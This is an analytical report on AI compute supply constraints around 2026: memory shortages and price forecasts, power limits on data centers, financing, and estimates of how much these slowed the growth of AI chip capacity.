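Companies that buy memory to resell it were pessimistic in the summer of 2026. C.K. Chang, chief executive of the Taiwanese memory module maker Apacer, expected price increases to slow but shortages to remain severe. Han (2026) reported the company's warning in *Memory module maker Apacer warns 2027 DRAM supply could fall 70%*. The 70% fall probably refers to the supply that big makers will leave for small buyers like Apacer, since it can't plausibly refer to world output, which is growing. SK Hynix has said that the shortage will probably last until 2028, and TrendForce wrote in July that the gap between supply and demand would widen in 2027.

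On November 25, TrendForce lowered its forecasts of 2027 memory revenue after Chinese cloud companies cut their orders. The cuts affected the two main kinds of memory differently, according to *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026). In DRAM, North American cloud companies quickly bought what the Chinese companies had given up, so the shortage continued. TrendForce now expects DRAM price increases to shrink each quarter and perhaps stop in the second half of 2027. In flash, which keeps data when the power is off, the Chinese cuts exceeded the extra North American orders. With flash output due to grow by 25 to 30 percent, TrendForce expects prices to start falling in the first half of 2027.

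One reason for the Chinese cuts was a lack of GPUs. A cloud company that can't get AI chips has no use for the drives that would have gone with them. So some of the weakness in memory demand came from the lack of GPUs rather than from AI companies wanting less computing capacity.

Two days later TrendForce added a warning about 2028. Buyers were reviewing their plans because of new American restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, possible changes in how Nvidia finances smaller cloud companies, and the American midterm elections, which might affect data center construction. すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) summarizes the two scenarios. In the base case, ordinary DRAM prices level off in late 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028. In the pessimistic case for memory makers, server companies draw down their inventories and prices start falling a quarter earlier. TechRadar's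 *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* reports that the brokerage GF Securities expects a price of $16 per gigabyte in 2027 to halve in 2028.

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Prices can stop rising while memory is still scarce if phone and PC makers can't pay more. Long-term contracts with price ceilings, which now cover about half of purchases, also slow price increases without adding supply. Ordinary DRAM would cost around seven times as much at the end of 2027 as in the third quarter of 2025, based on TrendForce's quarterly forecasts. If the price then halved, it would still be more than three times its third-quarter 2025 level.

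Even after the cut, TrendForce expects DRAM revenue to rise 69 percent in 2027, to $1,153 billion, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). That is well above the $903 billion TrendForce (2026) predicted in May. In August Gartner (2026) expected much less, $1,076 billion for all memory in 2027, whereas TrendForce's reduced forecasts for DRAM and flash add up to $1,572 billion. Given that gap, and how badly TrendForce underestimated the end of 2025, no forecast of when prices will turn deserves much confidence.

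The outlook for AI chip designers is probably worse than these averages suggest. TrendForce's scenarios for flat and falling prices cover only ordinary DRAM, and it expects HBM prices to rise steeply in 2027. If ordinary DRAM became cheaper, makers would again earn more by converting wafers to HBM, which would eventually increase its supply. But they would still need the machines and qualified products, so the HBM shortage would ease later than shortages in the rest of the memory market.

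### Are the makers holding back supply on purpose?

Three companies make more than 90 percent of the world's DRAM, and a shortage has brought them the largest profits in their history. This raises the question of whether they caused the shortage deliberately. *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026), an essay from an investment firm's research arm, quotes an industry consultant who calls the profits "literally free money" because the makers did nothing new to earn them.

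Burch, however, mainly suspects a buyer, OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI signed deals with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 wafers a month, or 10.8 million a year. Burch calculates that OpenAI's planned 10-gigawatt Stargate data centers need only about 3 million wafers in total. He suggests that OpenAI may be cornering the market so that people can't afford enough memory to run AI models on their own devices.

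The arithmetic is wrong, since 3 million circuit boards at half a wafer each come to 1.5 million wafers. Correcting it would make the apparent excess larger, but Burch also reports that a South Korean presidential adviser described the 900,000 wafers as an order for 2029, so the comparison still fails. In February 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix together could make only about 1.3 million wafers a month for all their customers, so OpenAI can't have been receiving anything close to the full amount when prices began to rise sharply. The announcement may well have frightened other companies into ordering early, which would raise prices without any plan to block rivals.

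The case for blaming memory makers for the shortage rests on how little they invested. In November 2025, TrendForce's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* described suppliers as wary of expanding after years of booms and gluts. Burch adds that Korean companies stored working secondhand machines instead of selling them to smaller manufacturers, though they did so because they feared American retaliation over sales to firms with Chinese ties.

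Yet there is little sign that makers are holding back memory they could produce today. A company that withholds supply must either stockpile finished goods or leave its lines idle. But Burch reports that inventories shrank from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks in December, and Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reports that they were still at historic lows in mid-2026. According to TrendForce, makers are raising output by moving to denser processes, expanding existing factories and switching their lines between products less often. The new contracts also cap prices, which is odd for companies trying to push prices as high as possible, although guaranteed sales protect them if the market collapses.

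Memory makers attribute the shortage to the years it takes to build a factory. A new one costs $15 billion to $20 billion, according to CSIS, and TrendForce expects those now under construction to add little supply before 2028. TrendForce (2025) judged that even extra spending would hardly raise output in 2026. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's production lines and lithography machines, according to Epoch AI. That would make expanding less risky, but new factories would still take years to build.

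It therefore looks unlikely that memory makers deliberately withheld output from existing factories, but their reluctance to build new ones before the boom is well documented. When three companies share a market, each knows that a big new factory will lower the price of everything it already sells, so caution can be profitable even without any agreement. Their current expansion is better evidence of their intentions than their failure to build in 2024. TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow by 27 percent in 2027 and total DRAM output to keep growing strongly through 2028, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep memory scarce.

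## Does electric power limit the growth of AI data centers?

A shortage of buildings with power left some AI chips idle in late 2025 and has since delayed individual data centers. Worldwide, though, chips were probably scarcer than power for most of 2026. That may be changing in the United States, where Morgan Stanley expects data center developers to fall about a third short of the electricity they need through 2028. Developers can get electricity without relying on the grid, at a cost that is small compared with that of the chips, so the shortage will probably delay data centers by months.

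### What a "power-limited" data center lacks

People use "power-limited" for several different problems. A region may have too few power plants to meet peak demand, such as on a hot summer afternoon. It may have enough plants but no free capacity on the lines to the site. New lines and on-site power plants depend on equipment with long backlogs, such as gas turbines and electrical transformers. Sometimes electricity is available nearby, but the data center that would use it isn't finished.

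Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has the electricity for its data centers, but the wires can't get it to them. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) says that utilities build for the few hours of highest demand, so the grid has plenty of spare power the rest of the time.

| What the site needs | Typical time |
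|---|---|
| Data center for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1–2 years |
| Data center of more than 1 gigawatt | 1–3 years |
| Small gas turbines, from order to operation | 18–24 months |
| Large combined-cycle gas turbines, from order to operation | 36–48 months |
| Off-grid solar with some gas backup | About 2 years |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | About 5 years |
| Grid connection for a new solar farm | 5–7 years |

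The building times come from Epoch AI's analysis of lead times, and the five-year wait comes from Akimitsu. The rest come from Epoch AI's article on the American power problem, which also warns that the turbine data are sparse. Combined-cycle plants use a gas turbine's exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, which saves fuel but takes longer to build. Transformers and transmission lines for a new site can also take years.

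Chips take about half a year to arrive after they are ordered, a data center building takes a year or so longer than that, and a new power plant on the grid takes the longest. Someone therefore has to commit to the plant long before anyone knows how many chips there will be to run.

### How many chips does a gigawatt run?

A data center uses electricity for much more than its AI chips. Epoch AI estimates the extra demand at full load, mostly from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. Other parts of the servers, such as CPUs, multiply the chips' power by 1.53. Network switches and management equipment multiply that by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by another 1.4:

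1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44

A chip rated at 1,000 watts therefore needs 2.44 kilowatts from the site's supply, so one gigawatt, or a million kilowatts, can run about 410,000 of them. At 1,200 watts per chip, the number drops to about 340,000. Epoch AI rounds the overhead factor up to 2.5 with its chip sales data, which gives 400,000 of the 1,000-watt chips.

Chips become more efficient each year, so the same gigawatt yields more compute. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement at roughly 40 percent a year. If the owner of a site that now runs 410,000 chips replaced them all after two years, the site could do the work of about 800,000 of today's chips on the same power supply. For compute to grow 2.5 times a year, power has to grow only about 1.8 times (2.5 divided by 1.4).

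Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts. If that rose to 1.8 times as much in 2026, it would add 24 gigawatts, more than the total capacity of the gas turbines that GE Vernova, one of the three big makers, produces in a year.

Owners can also free up power for new chips by removing old ones from existing data centers, as the research firm BloombergNEF suggests. This eases a power shortage only when new chips are available.

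### The case for a hard limit

After 25 years of nearly flat demand, the American power industry "got out of practice on building new infrastructure", an expert told Fortune (2026). NERC, which monitors the reliability of the North American grid, now projects that summer peak demand will rise by more than 224 gigawatts in ten years, up from the roughly 133 gigawatts it projected a year earlier.

A forecast that changes so much in a year is a risky basis for building a power plant that will run for decades. Utilities have raised their five-year spending plans by 20 percent since last year, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) questions whether the forecasts behind such spending are reliable. If the demand never comes, the utilities' other customers may have to pay for the unused plants.

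Turbine makers have been cautious for the same reason as chipmakers, according to Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI compute, in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. He says they would likely respond "You're kidding me" to a request for several times more turbines, because their industry had been flat for a decade. GE Vernova's backlog already runs into 2028.

Skilled workers are scarce too. Ping Cheng, chairman of the power equipment maker Delta Electronics, told investors in October 2026 that American data centers were falling behind because they lacked technicians for high-voltage direct-current systems as well as power. Tu (2026) reports in *Power shortages slow AI data-center builds as Delta expands HVDC, SOFC* that this has made Delta's delivery schedules harder to predict. Bryant (2026) reports in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* that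 top electricians now earn $750,000 a year.

Bryant also cites the market intelligence firm Currence, which found that half of the large data center projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground by the autumn. Almost half of the planned American capacity belongs to companies that have never built a data center. SoftBank-backed SB Energy has contracts for 8.8 gigawatts, much of it meant for OpenAI, but only a fraction is under construction and none is running.

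These counts probably overstate the effect of power. Developers announce more projects than they can finance, and a project that never starts because it has no lender looks the same in the data as one that can't get a grid connection.

Local opposition can stop a project even when power is available, and some places have imposed moratoria on construction. Residents' complaints about electricity bills have some basis. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale electricity prices rose by 76 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centers. Others blame the regional grid operator's flawed forecasts. But several states with many data centers had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

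The November 2026 midterm elections made investors more worried about such opposition. After Democratic wins, Meta's president said that new data centers would be harder to build, and the bank UBS estimated that about 30 percent of the American capacity due in 2028 was at risk of a pause (Sean, 2026, *SOX plunges 12.2% as midterm backlash hits AI chip demand timing*). Both predictions were made within days of the vote and concern sites that would open in about two years, so they can't explain any shortage in 2026.

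### Why developers can buy their way around the grid

Electricity costs far less than chips, which is the strongest reason to doubt that power sets a hard limit on data center growth. Epoch AI estimates that chips in the leading data centers cost roughly ten times as much as power. At that ratio, power is about 9 percent of the two costs combined, and a smaller share of the total once buildings and networks are included. Tripling the price of power would raise the combined cost of chips and power by only 18 percent.

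If chips lose value evenly over their lives, whether or not anyone uses them, each month they wait for power wastes as much money as ten months of electricity would cost. A developer with chips in storage should therefore be willing to pay several times the normal price for power to start sooner. For example, small gas turbines can cost over 50 percent more than combined-cycle ones but arrive up to two years earlier.

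Data centers that bypass the grid most often use gas, because an on-site gas plant can run before the site has a grid connection. GE Vernova plans to make 20 gigawatts of turbines a year by 2026 and 24 by 2028. Siemens plans to make 22 a year through 2027 and over 30 by 2028. Epoch AI calculates that these plans total more than 200 gigawatts by 2030, excluding other manufacturers, and compares that with the about 100 gigawatts American AI data centers might need by then.

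The margin is smaller than it looks. The United States provides between 20 and 40 percent of these companies' revenue, so at current shares it would get 40 to 80 of the 200 gigawatts. Grid planners count on only about 80 percent of gas capacity at peak times, which reduces that to 32 to 64 gigawatts, and ordinary utilities also want turbines. The argument therefore depends on AI companies outbidding other buyers, as with leading-edge wafers. They have begun to do so, with AI accounting for about 65 percent of Siemens's recent orders.

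Solar power is easier to expand but harder for data centers to use. If the United States installed 40 gigawatts a year, it would add 200 gigawatts in five years, but Epoch AI counts this as only 40 gigawatts of data center supply because the sun doesn't always shine. Batteries help for a few hours at a time. A solar supply of 2 gigawatts needs about as much land as Manhattan, and Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center that would run mainly on solar.

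Data centers could also use the grid's spare capacity by cutting their own demand at peak times. According to a study cited by Epoch AI, the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts of new load if data centers cut their annual electricity use by 0.25 percent. The cuts would be spread over about 85 hours a year, with an average cut of a quarter during those hours. Training runs already survive frequent chip failures, so brief interruptions shouldn't ruin them.

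Google has agreed to cut its power use this way in Indiana and Tennessee, but nobody has tried this at a scale close to 76 gigawatts. Technology companies objected when PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed a scheme that could become mandatory. Flexible demand frees generating capacity but doesn't add power lines, so it can't help a site that has no line.

Some developers can instead build in countries with more spare renewable power, or divide a training run among several sites linked by fiber-optic cable. Epoch AI concludes that power constraints will probably add months rather than years to construction times.

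### Colossus and two sites in trouble

The best example of building around the grid is Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in August 2024. xAI built it in 122 days, although a site of that size usually takes one to two years. Colossus had over 100,000 H100 chips and a 140-megawatt power supply, or at most 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

xAI didn't wait for a grid connection. It rented gas generation and started running turbines before it had permits for them. This is how it could finish in four months when even small turbines take at least 18 months to order and install. The method has limits, because there are only so many turbines to rent, and a one-gigawatt site would need about seven times as many.

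The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in nearby neighborhoods after the turbines arrived. This gives other communities a reason to demand permits before companies install turbines.

In Australia, the data center company NEXTDC removed about A$140 million of contracts at its M3 site from its fiscal 2027 forecast when work on the grid supply stalled, according to Second Order by TKN's *AI Data Centers Stack* (2026).

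Generating power from gas on site doesn't always avoid this kind of delay, because the developer may have to wait for a pipeline. Project Jupiter, a New Mexico data center that Oracle plans to rent, needs a gas pipeline that has run into permitting problems. Oracle told investors that the project was on schedule, but it also issued a force majeure notice, a legal claim that events beyond its control may excuse it from some obligations.

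### Were chips waiting for power in 2026?

The best-known evidence that power limits the growth of AI data centers comes from Microsoft. In late 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke on a podcast of "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as TechRadar reported. He said he lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for servers. The fuller quotation in Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) shows that he was complaining about slow construction near power as well as about power itself. Microsoft had also slowed its data center construction earlier that year, which may have contributed to the shortage.

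In January 2026 C.C. Wei of TSMC gave the opposite account. Cloud companies had told him that they began arranging their power five or six years earlier, and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". They had a motive to say so, since they wanted more wafers. They would also have started before ChatGPT was released, so they can't have planned for anything like the current demand. Still, TSMC checked the supply of turbines, cooling systems and racks itself, and Wei described the results as "so far, so good".

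Amazon seems to have been short of nearly everything it needs for its data centers. In July its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that even $220 billion of capital spending would not buy enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and that he expected the same in 2027. Higher prices for memory and other components accounted for $20 billion of that budget (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). Amazon also plans to double its power capacity by the end of 2027 (Chen, 2026, *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027*).

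On Amazon's October earnings call, Jassy said that the company was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers took the capacity almost immediately. That is about 2.25 million chips a year. At 2.44 kilowatts each, they would need 5.5 gigawatts, so Amazon was evidently finding a lot of data center space with power.

Power can be scarce even when few chips sit idle. Amazon buys servers only a few months before a data center opens, so if a lack of power delays the opening, the company can order its chips later instead of storing them. Chip orders then weaken, which is hard to tell apart from a drop in demand.

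By October more of the evidence pointed to power. Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that there were "more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them". Nvidia's latest financial report listed shortages of land, power, buildings and capital as possible limits on its results, according to 卜's Chinese article *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用* on Bryant's column. Nvidia has also guaranteed $105 billion of OpenAI's lease obligations to help SB Energy build. A chip company has little reason to take that risk unless it fears its customers will run out of places for its chips.

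According to the same article, companies own nearly $350 billion of AI assets that they have not yet put to use. That sum probably includes half-finished buildings, so it can't show how many chips are waiting for power.

Yet packaging and HBM were still scarce in the autumn, which suggests that large numbers of chips were not piling up unpowered, since their owners would then have had reason to cut orders. The Chinese cloud companies that cut memory orders did so partly because they lacked GPUs. Owners can also send chips to sites that have power, so a delay at one site reduces the world's working compute only if other sites have no room.

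However, orders placed in late 2026 are for chips that will arrive in 2027, and Morgan Stanley's predicted shortfall covers the years through 2028. Its forecast is closer to Epoch AI's "months, but not years" of delay than it seems. If the power that AI needs grows 1.8 times a year, a one-third shortfall puts supply about eight months behind demand. Owners would also leave their least efficient chips unplugged first, so they would lose less than a third of their compute. The delay would grow to years only if power supply kept growing more slowly than demand.

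## Did AI computing capacity grow more slowly while parts were short?

Growth in new AI compute slowed, but mostly in 2024, before memory ran short. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth slowed mainly because Nvidia's customers had finished a one-time switch to a much faster chip. It has since been fairly steady through a packaging shortage and then a memory shortage. Chip rental prices suggest that growth would have been faster in 2026 if parts had been plentiful.

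### Two growth rates for the same quantity

In January 2026 Epoch AI published a higher figure, 3.3 times a year since 2022. The summary *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Comparing the January figure with October's 2.5 makes it look as if growth dropped sharply during 2026.

AI computing capacity didn't grow more slowly while parts were short, because the January and October figures measure the same thing over different periods. The January trend includes the 2023 surge, which the October figure leaves out. In *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Emberson describes the January method as a trend fitted to the compute sold each quarter, which the October figure also tracks. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages about 3.3 times a year (the cube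 root of 6 × 2.5 × 2.5).

The January average may also be a little too high. Epoch AI's chip sales data start in 2022 for Nvidia, in 2023 for Google and in 2024 for all other companies. Amazon, AMD and Huawei made up a quarter of the total in the first three months of 2024, so part of the growth in any trend that spans that date comes from adding them to the data.

The series counts chips that makers have delivered, whether or not anyone has plugged them in, so a power shortage lowers it only if buyers order fewer chips. For most individual chips, Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Growth rates are more reliable if the errors stay similar from quarter to quarter.

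### Why growth fell after 2023

Epoch AI's January data list sales by chip and quarter, so Nvidia's growth can be split into increases in the number of chips and in the compute per chip.

| Nvidia's AI chips | Q3 2022 to Q3 2023 | Q3 2023 to Q3 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.8 times | 2.7 times |
| Compute per chip | 2.6 times | 0.9 times |
| Total compute | 4.6 times | 2.4 times |

Nvidia's chip shipments grew faster in the second year than in the first, but its total compute grew only about half as fast as it had in the first year. In the third quarter of 2022, nearly all of its AI chips were A100s, each with about a third of the computing capacity of an H100. A year later, about four in five were H100s or the similar H800s. This one-time switch multiplied compute per chip by 2.6, compared with a long-run average of 1.6 times a year. In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia had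 not yet shipped its next chip, the B200, and about a quarter of its shipments were H20s, chips for the Chinese market with only 15 percent of an H100's capacity.

The numbers depend on the quarter chosen. Nvidia shipped few chips in early 2023, so growth measured from then looks higher, with the number of chips rising 4.5-fold in the year to the first quarter of 2024. But none of these comparisons shows that a shortage of parts slowed the growth in chip numbers between 2023 and 2024.

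The timing doesn't fit a parts shortage either. Advanced packaging was already a binding constraint in 2023, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. So the fastest growth on record came in a year when packaging was short. For Nvidia and Google combined, annual growth then fell from 5.9 times in the first quarter of 2024 to 2.6 times in the third, before HBM became the tighter limit in 2025.

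Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. They may reflect another gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. In the last changeover, shipments of Nvidia's H100 and H200 fell from about 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 681,000 in the fourth, when Nvidia shipped its first 201,000 B200s. A company that expects a better chip within months has reason to delay orders for the old one, and in sales data that delay looks much like a shortage.

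### Faster growth at single sites and at Google

The size of the largest AI data center has grown faster than total chip sales. According to Epoch AI, it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of about 3.3x a year. A Google site in Nebraska was the largest that month, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and Meta's Prometheus reached about 760,000 in May 2026. By November the largest was Musk's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI had expected to reach 1.1 million in July.

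A record for one site is weak evidence of total supply, because companies can concentrate their chips in one place even when chips are scarce. It does show that the shortages hadn't stopped the biggest projects by mid-2026. Known plans imply slower growth from here. The next record on Epoch AI's list is a Google site with 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, owned by the data center company QTS, is due to reach 3.5 million that November, and Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, the record would double about every ten months. Companies may still announce larger sites, though a project that size would already have to be well under way to open by then. Several other sites were also due to reach about a million by the end of 2026, so computing capacity was growing at more sites than just the largest.

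Shipments of Google's TPUs rose even more sharply. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips and supplies them, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPU compute in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent, to roughly 800,000, and a shift to more powerful models raised the compute per chip by about 20 percent.

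One quarter of doubling doesn't establish a trend. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom earned $16.7 billion from AI chips in its fiscal third quarter and expected $21.7 billion in the fourth, 30 percent more. Google's gain may also have come partly at the expense of others, since packaging lines working on TPUs can't work on Nvidia's chips at the same time.

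Measured growth also depends on the unit. H100-equivalents count only 8-bit arithmetic operations. Epoch AI's inference index also accounts for memory and the links between chips, and it shows capacity for running agents growing 4.6 times in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. The capacity that depends most on memory grew faster than the rest during a memory shortage because designers kept adding more and faster memory to each chip.

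### A test with two prices

Prices can help show whether buyers wanted more chips than they got, which sales alone can't show. Prices rise when supply is the limit, because buyers bid against each other, and fall when demand is the limit, because sellers compete for customers.

The most useful price is the hourly rent for an AI chip, because it reflects what someone will pay for working compute now. But a rented chip also needs a building, electricity and an owner who could afford it, so high rents alone don't show that parts are short. Memory and packaging prices help show whether they are. If companies were short of power or money instead, they would order fewer chips, and memory and packaging would get cheaper.

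| What limits new AI compute | Chip rents | Prices of memory and packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Customers want less AI | Fall | Fall |
| Too little power or too few buildings | Rise | Fall |
| Buyers can't finance chips | Rise | Fall |
| Too few parts | Rise | Rise |

Chip rental prices and parts prices were both high in 2026. Older chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, but CNAS found that the H100 cost more to rent in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier. Ordinary DRAM cost about five times as much as a year before, and TSMC was considering raising its packaging prices.

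Rents stayed high into the autumn, although estimates of the level differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October rent for an H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, at $2.74 an hour based on actual deals and at a median of $3.53 in advertisements. The advertised median comes from only 36 listings, and asking prices tend to be higher than what customers pay. Even at $2.74, an H100 in constant use earns back its typical $25,000 purchase price in about 13 months, before power and other costs.

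In the week to November 28, the B200's implied rent rose 4.7 percent to $9.52 an hour, while the B300's fell 5.7 percent to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Rents for the older H100 and H200 also rose. A general drop in demand should have lowered rents for the oldest chips first, since they do the least work for their electricity. One week of prices in a thin market is weak evidence, but it shows no sign of a glut.

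Demand for AI seems to have kept growing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand nearly triples relative to capacity each year. The starting levels are much less certain. Epoch AI put capacity at the end of 2025 at between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on how much text each request contains, and demand at between 200 million and 4 billion, so the world may have had spare capacity then. Token counts also mix small, cheap models with large ones, so tenfold growth in tokens doesn't mean tenfold growth in the compute that customers want.

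The two-price test has weaknesses. Memory prices rose partly because of demand for ordinary servers, and component orders run months ahead of deliveries. Different companies can also face different limits at the same time. CNAS, relying largely on what companies have said, concludes that power was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025 and that chips became the most common in 2026. It adds that a company short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. The earlier power shortage may therefore have caused part of the 2026 parts shortage.

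### Did buyers run out of money?

A lack of money probably doesn't explain any slowdown up to mid-2026. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion in capital expenditure for the year, according to CNAS. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that hyperscaler spending rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, slightly above Epoch AI's projection.

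AI developers with far less cash could borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for data centers and chips that Anthropic will use. Anthropic announced the plan in November 2025, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. A separate company borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers part of the loss on $30 billion of the debt.

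Lenders charged 5.75 percent on most of that protected debt. They lent the other $4.5 billion at 8.5 percent, without Broadcom's support, and agreed to be repaid last. Lenders were thus willing to take some direct risk on Anthropic, though most of the money depended on a supplier's guarantee. Epoch AI concludes that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. However, Anthropic's revenue grew more than fivefold by May 2026, and a developer with slower growth might not get such terms.

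The Information argues instead that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and puts the total cost of meeting demand in 2030 at close to $7 trillion. These figures are a good reason to expect funding problems later in the decade, but they are weaker evidence that capital was the main bottleneck in 2026, when buyers had enough money to bid memory prices up several-fold.

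Financing became less secure during the year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the five big hyperscalers' capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would need to borrow or draw on savings. Nvidia may also pull back from financing its own customers, which IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* expects would hurt AI developers and smaller cloud companies first.

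The SOX index of chip company shares fell 12.2 percent, according to Sean's report on the November midterms. This drop can't explain chip sales up to July, because buyers had ordered those chips long before. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares and may make lenders more cautious, so any effect on compute would appear in 2027 or later. Falling shares and high compute rents suggest that investors doubt future demand while customers are still paying for all the compute they can get.

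### How expensive memory reduces what a budget buys

High memory prices can slow AI scaling even if suppliers fill every order. Suppose a company spends $100 million on servers, including $20 million for memory. If memory triples in price, the same servers cost $140 million. On its original budget, the company can buy only 71 percent as many.

In August 2026 TrendForce projected that the big cloud companies' capital expenditure would rise 98 percent in 2026 and 50 percent in 2027, while the share spent on DRAM and flash would rise from 47 percent in 2026 to 68 percent in 2027. If total spending in 2026 is 100, 47 goes to memory and 53 to everything else. In 2027 the total is 150 and 102 goes to memory, which leaves 48. Spending on logic, packaging, networks, buildings and power equipment would therefore fall by 9 percent.

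Performance per dollar also improves. Epoch AI estimates that it doubles about every 2.5 years, or grows by a factor of 1.32 a year. The last column below applies that rate to all non-memory spending, which is a rough assumption because buildings and power equipment don't improve as fast as chips.

| Memory's share of 2027 spending | Left for everything else | Change from 2026 | New compute compared with 2026 |
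|---|---|---|---|
| 47% (unchanged) | 79.5 | +50% | 2.0 times |
| 55% | 67.5 | +27% | 1.7 times |
| 60% | 60 | +13% | 1.5 times |
| 68% (TrendForce) | 48 | –9% | 1.2 times |

If memory's share did not change, a 50 percent larger budget would buy about 2.0 times as much new compute, compared with the recent 2.5 times. Slower budget growth would therefore account for the drop from 2.5 to 2.0, and memory would account for the further drop to 1.2.

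A 68 percent share is consistent with forecasts of memory makers' revenue. If the five American companies' $700 billion grew by half, 68 percent of the new total would be about $714 billion. That is 45 percent of the $1,572 billion that TrendForce now expects from all DRAM and flash sales in 2027, and data centers already take well over half of the world's memory.

The starting figure of 47 percent is harder to reconcile with what happened in 2026. If spending nearly doubled to 100 that year, it was about 50 in 2025. If memory took a fifth of that, 40 was left for everything else. Non-memory spending then grew only from 40 to 53, or about a third, enough for perhaps 1.7 times as much new compute as in 2025. Epoch AI's sales data show faster growth than that, at least into the summer. Amazon's account also suggests a smaller effect, because the company blamed memory and other components for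 only $20 billion of its $220 billion budget. However, that sum may cover only the price increases since Amazon's previous budget, and many of the chips delivered early in the year contained memory bought at older prices.

The effect on AI compute also depends on what TrendForce counts as memory spending. Cloud companies buy DRAM and flash for ordinary servers and storage as well as for AI. They get most of their HBM inside chips from Nvidia and others, and pay for it in the price of the chip. A company whose memory bill doubles can delay new storage systems or keep old servers longer and still buy its AI chips. CNAS reports that Meta is already extending the life of some older data centers because it can't get enough new servers. If companies put AI chips first in this way, AI compute would grow faster than the table suggests, and other computing would grow more slowly.

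The 68 percent figure predates TrendForce's November cuts to its 2027 memory forecasts, so it now looks too high. Memory's share will probably still rise, but a figure nearer 60 percent seems more likely. New compute would then grow about 1.5 times if budgets rise as planned, or a little faster if companies cut back on ordinary servers.

Adding this price effect to the number of chips lost to a physical shortage would count the same loss twice, because the high price is how the market reduces orders to match supply.

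### How much of the slowdown came from parts?

Parts shortages explain very little of the fall in compute growth from sixfold to 2.5-fold. Nvidia's chip shipments sped up over the period when its compute growth halved, so the slowdown came from smaller gains in compute per chip. With better supply, Nvidia might have shipped even more chips in 2024, but compute growth would still have dropped once the switch to the H100 was over.

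Shortages of parts probably slowed growth in 2026, and one of the few estimates of how much is for Google's TPUs. According to CNAS, analysts cut their forecast of TPU production for the year from 4 million chips to 3 million, reportedly because of a lack of CoWoS packaging. If every chip designer had lost a quarter of its output, new compute would have grown 2.5 times instead of 3.3 times.

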